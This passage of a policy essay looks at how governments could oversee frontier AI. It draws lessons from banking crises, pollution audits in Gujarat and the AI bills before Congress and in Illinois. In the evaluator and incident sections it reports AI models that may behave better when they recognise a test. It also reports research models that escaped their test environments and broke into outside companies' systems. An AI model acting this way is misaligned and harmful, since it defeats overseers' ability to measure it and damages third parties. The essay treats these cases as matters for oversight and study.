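The American savings and loan crisis supports the idea that regulators act sooner when they have the money and legal powers to deal with failed banks. By 1987 the industry's insurance fund was insolvent, so officials could not afford to close the worst institutions. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation and gave it public money, and by the end of 1995 the corporation had dealt with 747 failed institutions. Japan's authorities also moved faster once they had money and full legal powers. But both countries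 changed their supervisors at about the same time, so money and powers alone may not explain the faster action.

Japanese officials privately estimated the banks' bad loans in 1992 even though they had no remedy. But lacking one gave them a reason not to publish the estimate or order the inspections that would have confirmed it. METR, by contrast, is an outsider with no power over Anthropic. It published an unwelcome conclusion, and nobody would have blamed it for failing to fix the problem. The claim therefore fits best where an agency would be held responsible for a danger once it had officially found it.

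Having the power to act is not enough on its own, either. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited. Japan's new financial agency had ample powers by 2001, but it still had not made banks classify their loans to a failing supermarket group as doubtful. Prepared powers remove one reason to delay, and a fixed trigger is meant to deal with some of the others.

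Preparation also means deciding who will do what. Mehta proposes setting up specialist groups in advance for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would be independent of the developer that reported the problem and would have a written plan, with steps such as cutting a model off from networks or withdrawing access to it.

The groups would also need a plan for the model's users. If hospitals, banks and software companies depended on a model, officials would hesitate to switch it off, much as Japan's ministry hesitated to close a bank whose borrowers had nowhere else to go. Large banks must now write "living wills" explaining how the authorities could wind them up without destabilizing the financial system. A developer could similarly keep an older, safer version of its model ready for customers to switch to within hours.

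### Four plans for new powers

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out his own principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

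| Plan | Power to block | Who tests | Waiting periods and limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None |
| MONITOR Act | Release without prior approval | Independent organisations | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Regulator can require limits on how fast capabilities or inputs grow |
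| Amodei's principles | Commercial release, and internal training or use | Government agencies or licensed organisations | A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next, and a limit on the industry's pace |

Amodei suggests the wait might last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for its own models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

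His plan is much stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

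The word "imminent" is the main weakness. By the time officials could prove that a disaster was imminent, the model might already be in use, or a thief might have copied it. Japan's old definition of a bad loan had the same flaw, because it covered only loans with payments more than six months late.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in controlling the pace of AI development. Its regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it could make as much progress in that time as it once made in three years.

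The government would get its most drastic power, emergency orders to halt a model, almost immediately, but would wait a year and a half for the milder ones. Braithwaite's study of Australian agencies suggests that officials with only a drastic power rarely use it. Congress could avoid this problem by making some intermediate powers available sooner, such as ordering more tests or a short delay.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a Columbia University professor told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

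### Error, rigidity and abuse

A trigger will sometimes stop a safe model. Suppose that 10 of every 200 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. A rule that banned all 28 flagged models would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, even though the test is fairly accurate. This is a good reason to make the automatic response mild and reversible, such as a few weeks' delay for closer tests, and to ban only models that fail those too.

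Fixed rules can also do damage while firms adjust to them. In research that Nakashima and Ogawa cite, American banks that came under corrective action cut their lending significantly faster than other banks. An AI rule might similarly lead companies to hold back useful products to stay well clear of a threshold. It could also lock in a measure that soon goes out of date. Mehta would review the reporting requirements at least once a year and allow emergency changes in between. Frequent revision gives companies more chances to lobby for a weaker rule, so the regulator should publish its reasons for each change.

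Governments can also abuse these powers. When the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models under export controls in June 2026, senators had to ask what criteria it had used. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a release to the commerce secretary, a political appointee who might favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The process could include written reasons, a quick appeal to a court and an expiry date for every emergency order. A fixed trigger also offers some protection, because officials who cannot choose when to act have fewer chances to act out of spite.

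The remaining objection is that limits on pace would protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. If every developer had to progress at the same rate, their ranking might stay fixed, as the ranking of Japan's banks did when the ministry rationed new branches.

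A ceiling on capability holds back only companies that have reached it, so those behind can catch up. A limit on each company's rate of growth would keep them behind, and heavy compliance costs could do the same to small firms. The ceiling is therefore better for competition, though it would also let foreign competitors close the gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

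## Can overseers stay independent when the expertise sits in the companies?

Few people are qualified to take the measurements that set off a trigger, and they often have ties to the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and some of the best evidence on how to deal with it comes from an experiment on factories in India.

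### Auditors whom the factory pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

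Under the old system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the required measurements usually cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

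The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
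- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

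Repeating only a fifth of the readings can strongly deter auditors from inventing them. If an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that somebody will repeat at least one of them.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, without repeat readings a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The regulator also wanted the experiment to succeed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team.

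### Illinois's audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require audits of large frontier developers. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer |
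| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | In practice, yes | Only on accuracy, in the second year | No |
| Who repeats part of the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | The act requires nobody to |

The act forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bans payments that depend on the findings. But an auditor can still hope for next year's contract. Suppose each audit earns a firm $500,000 in profit, and a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the job each year while a tough one has a 50% chance. The lenient auditor can then expect nine more audits (0.9 / 0.1) and the tough one only one (0.5 / 0.5). Leniency would be worth $4 million in expected profit, even though no payment depended on the findings.

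Illinois could fix this without a new tax. The act already makes large developers pay the state a share of the cost of running the law, so the state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. CIO Dive reports that California's governor has signed two bills, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. A state could draw auditors at random from such a registry.

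The registry's standards will be important, and interested parties have already tried to shape these laws. The group that sponsored a 2025 version of the verification bill hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That version would have shielded developers of certified models from lawsuits over injuries. A CalMatters summary of the registry bill, from before the bill became law, includes an exemption that would let some licensed accountants avoid the bill's independence standards.

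Gujarat's system would not transfer perfectly. Its engineers could measure the same chimney again, but an Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the developer's own safety framework, and two honest auditors might disagree. A second team could more usefully repeat a random sample of the developer's safety tests and compare the scores. Random assignment also works less well with only a few auditors and developers, since every auditor will soon have worked with every developer.

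### When access is the fee

Evaluators such as METR, which take no payment, still need the companies' permission to come back. Losing access could hurt them nearly as much as losing a client hurts an auditor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current findings. The standard's check on employment also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but the loopholes show only that a captured evaluator could meet the standard.

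A legal right of access would help more than a better disclosure form. The EU's code of practice already requires developers that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. But if the developer picks the evaluators, they still have a reason to please it. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the evaluators itself.

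### A second overseer

Governments can also give two bodies the same job, so that one may catch what the other misses or ignores. American banking shows that the result depends on how the two divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues studied federal and state supervisors who took turns supervising the same banks, and found that the federal ones were much tougher.

The supervisors rated each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme trouble), inspecting it every 12 or 18 months. Federal supervisors were tougher than state ones, especially when rating a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. State supervisors partly undid this by upgrading banks more often when their turn came. Banks that federal supervisors had rated worse than state supervisors did were more likely to end up in severe distress, and a gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40% higher likelihood. Tougher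 federal inspections did not slow the growth of new lending, at least in the short run, so borrowers seem to have gained little from the states' leniency.

Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors oversaw these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks whose supervisors switched to taking turns with similar banks whose supervisors did not. The banks under rotation got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Rotation reduced the burden on banks but made supervision more lenient. A second overseer therefore seems to help most when it works alongside the first rather than alternating with it.

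Illinois's AI law allows this kind of replacement. If a federal law sets at least equivalent requirements, the state can let developers follow that law instead. The attorney general could still sue a developer that broke the federal rules. But two agencies can enforce the same rules very differently, as they have in American banking, so Illinois would lose some protection if it stopped checking developers' compliance itself.

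Overlap also does little good if firms can choose the more lenient overseer. American banks can switch between state and national charters, and state supervisors are funded partly by fees that rise with a bank's size. State supervisors were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal supervisors, with banks one standard deviation larger than average. The fees may not be the reason, since large banks are also harder to understand and matter more to the local economy. AI developers have even more freedom to choose, because they can refuse the American and British testers altogether. Requiring developers to give several bodies the same access at the same time would remove that choice.

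### Keeping promotion separate

In one study, state bank supervisors were most lenient when their local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap in leniency between state and federal supervisors by about half, a larger effect than that of any other factor studied. This is good evidence for separating oversight from promoting an industry, because it shows officials going easier on firms without any sign of corruption.

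The United States separated promotion from regulation in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power. Japan took nuclear safety away from its economy ministry after the Fukushima accident. For AI, all three bills before Congress would instead put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. An independent agency would still face politicians who want growth, as Japan's financial agency did in 2008, but its head would not also be responsible for the industry's sales.

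### People who change jobs

Rules on job moves usually target officials who go easy on a company because they hope to work there. To test whether this happens, Agarwal and colleagues used the online CVs of former state bank examiners to count how many had moved into finance. States that lost more examiners to finance were tougher, the opposite of what we would expect if hopes of a job made examiners lenient. A one-standard-deviation increase in such moves went with about 25% less leniency. The researchers suggest that banks hire good examiners, who find more problems. States with more experienced examiners, or with more spending on training, were also tougher.

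This is a comparison between states, so it cannot rule out favours in individual cases. Studies of other American agencies have had mixed results. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms that defend companies against it had generally pursued tougher outcomes before they left. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference may be that law firms value the ability to handle hard cases, while companies applying for patents mainly want patents. An AI developer might hire an evaluator for skill at finding flaws, or to reward a friendly report.

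A cooling-off period bars officials from joining companies they oversaw for a time after they leave. American law, for example, stops a senior bank examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank from taking a job there for a year. The examiner can still work for thousands of other banks. In AI, even a rule this narrow would be harsh, because someone who had examined all the leading developers in the past year could not work for any of them. This might put off the people a regulator most needs. The regulator could pay former staff during the ban, or apply the ban only to the company whose evaluation they had led.

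People also move from the companies into oversight. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, an organisation that works on audits of frontier AI and endorsed the Illinois law, according to MINT Research. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with such a background would struggle to find staff. It would do better to bar new staff from examining their former employer for a year or two and let them examine its competitors, whose methods they would understand.

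Higher pay can make officials more honest by giving them more to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. In AI the pay gap is too large for this to work well. Suppose an examiner earns $200,000 a year and a developer would pay $800,000. If a friendly report raised the chance of a job offer by ten percentage points, the report would be worth an expected $60,000 a year to the examiner. A $100,000 raise would lower that only to $50,000. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter an examiner whose next job would pay several times as much. Higher salaries are still worthwhile because they help an agency recruit people who can understand a model without relying on its developer.

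Rotation on its own has a poor record. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports, and Japan's finance ministry moved its inspection chiefs on before they had learned much about banks. An AI regulator could instead move a few examiners at a time from one developer to another. The examiners would keep their expertise, and each team would always include some people who knew the company.

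### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
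- Models can recognise that they are in a test and may behave better because of it.

Evaluators check whether a model suspects it is being tested mainly by reading its written reasoning, which they can do only if the developer lets them. In May 2026 Apollo Research (2026) listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had speculated in their reasoning about being in a test. A more capable model may notice a test without writing that down. Apollo's business is evaluating models and it wants to work inside the companies, so it has an interest in arguing for such access. But its main example is convincing. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

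In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, and to let them go directly to the board. It also calls for several evaluator organisations in each company, protection against lawsuits, and funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering.

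OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that the company had acted voluntarily. But he judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. Companies can make such promises quickly and then narrow them in the contract, and an evaluator that objects may lose its place.

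Even full access does not guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The investigation at OpenAI in August illustrates the difficulty. The investigators had more messages than they could read in six days, and some of the transcripts were fake. Evaluators can get more out of their access if they:

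- decide before they arrive what they want to find out, and what result would change their minds;
- choose their own sample of records, so that the company cannot steer them to the best ones;
- compare records from separate systems, which are harder to falsify together.

Technology may solve part of the problem. A company that sees the test questions can train its model on them, and an evaluator with a copy of the model could leak it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, which can in principle run the test while keeping each side's secrets from the other. Evaluators would still have to see a company's procedures and staff for themselves to judge them.

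Working inside a company also makes it easier to grow too close to it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that good incentives can overcome much of this problem. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator may work alongside the company's staff for months. The American nuclear regulator has long faced this risk with the inspectors it stations at power plants. It pays them itself and limits how long they can stay at one plant, usually to seven years. AI evaluators could serve much shorter terms and have colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

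### Who decides what to publish

An evaluator who finds a danger but is not allowed to disclose it can warn only the company. Disclosure terms vary widely. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked developers which terms they used, with options ranging from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model was out to having the company review the report, possibly redact it, and publish it itself. According to a summary of OpenAI's terms by Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews evaluators' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. That purpose is reasonable, but the company still decides which information is too risky to publish.

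Illinois leaves the same decision to the developer. Its auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to take notes or copies away. The developer then redacts the audit report as it thinks necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive redacted copies. This is hard to justify, because the act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so the state could read the full report without making it public.

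The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would limit redactions to a few purposes and make the process time-limited. It would also help to give each redaction an expiry date. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence because it could help competitors, but research methods that give a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. An independent referee could settle disputes over what to remove, but would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real secret from an embarrassing fact, and so would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

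### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees may learn of a problem long before any evaluator does. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits them for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered or verified it.

Illinois forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in them. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on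 another team who discovers a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Embedded evaluators are not the developer's employees, so they need separate protection.

Incident reports can help other companies find their own problems. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Illinois's rules would probably not have led to this discovery. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened, and Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins. Such a break-in also might not count as a reportable incident under Illinois's rules, as under California's law. Illinois will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, once a year from 2029.

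The reports also go to the attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer for penalties under the act. An incident is not an offence in itself, but a report could reveal that the developer had ignored its own safety framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A cautious company lawyer would therefore read the definition of an incident as narrowly as possible.

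A second channel could work more like the one NASA runs for pilots. A body with technical experts and no power to punish would collect reports of near misses from companies and individual employees, and pass the lessons to every developer within days. Regulators could not use these reports as evidence, but they could still investigate the same events by other means. As in aviation, the protection would not cover crimes, deliberate violations or incidents that caused serious harm, so that a company could not escape punishment for its worst conduct by reporting it.

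Anonymity would be much harder to keep than in aviation. NASA receives reports from people across the whole aviation system, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of an unusual incident might identify the company. Companies' willingness to report would therefore depend mainly on the ban on using reports as evidence. The body would also need a duty to alert a regulator at once when a report pointed to an urgent danger, so that nobody overlooked a warning like the one about the 737 MAX manual.
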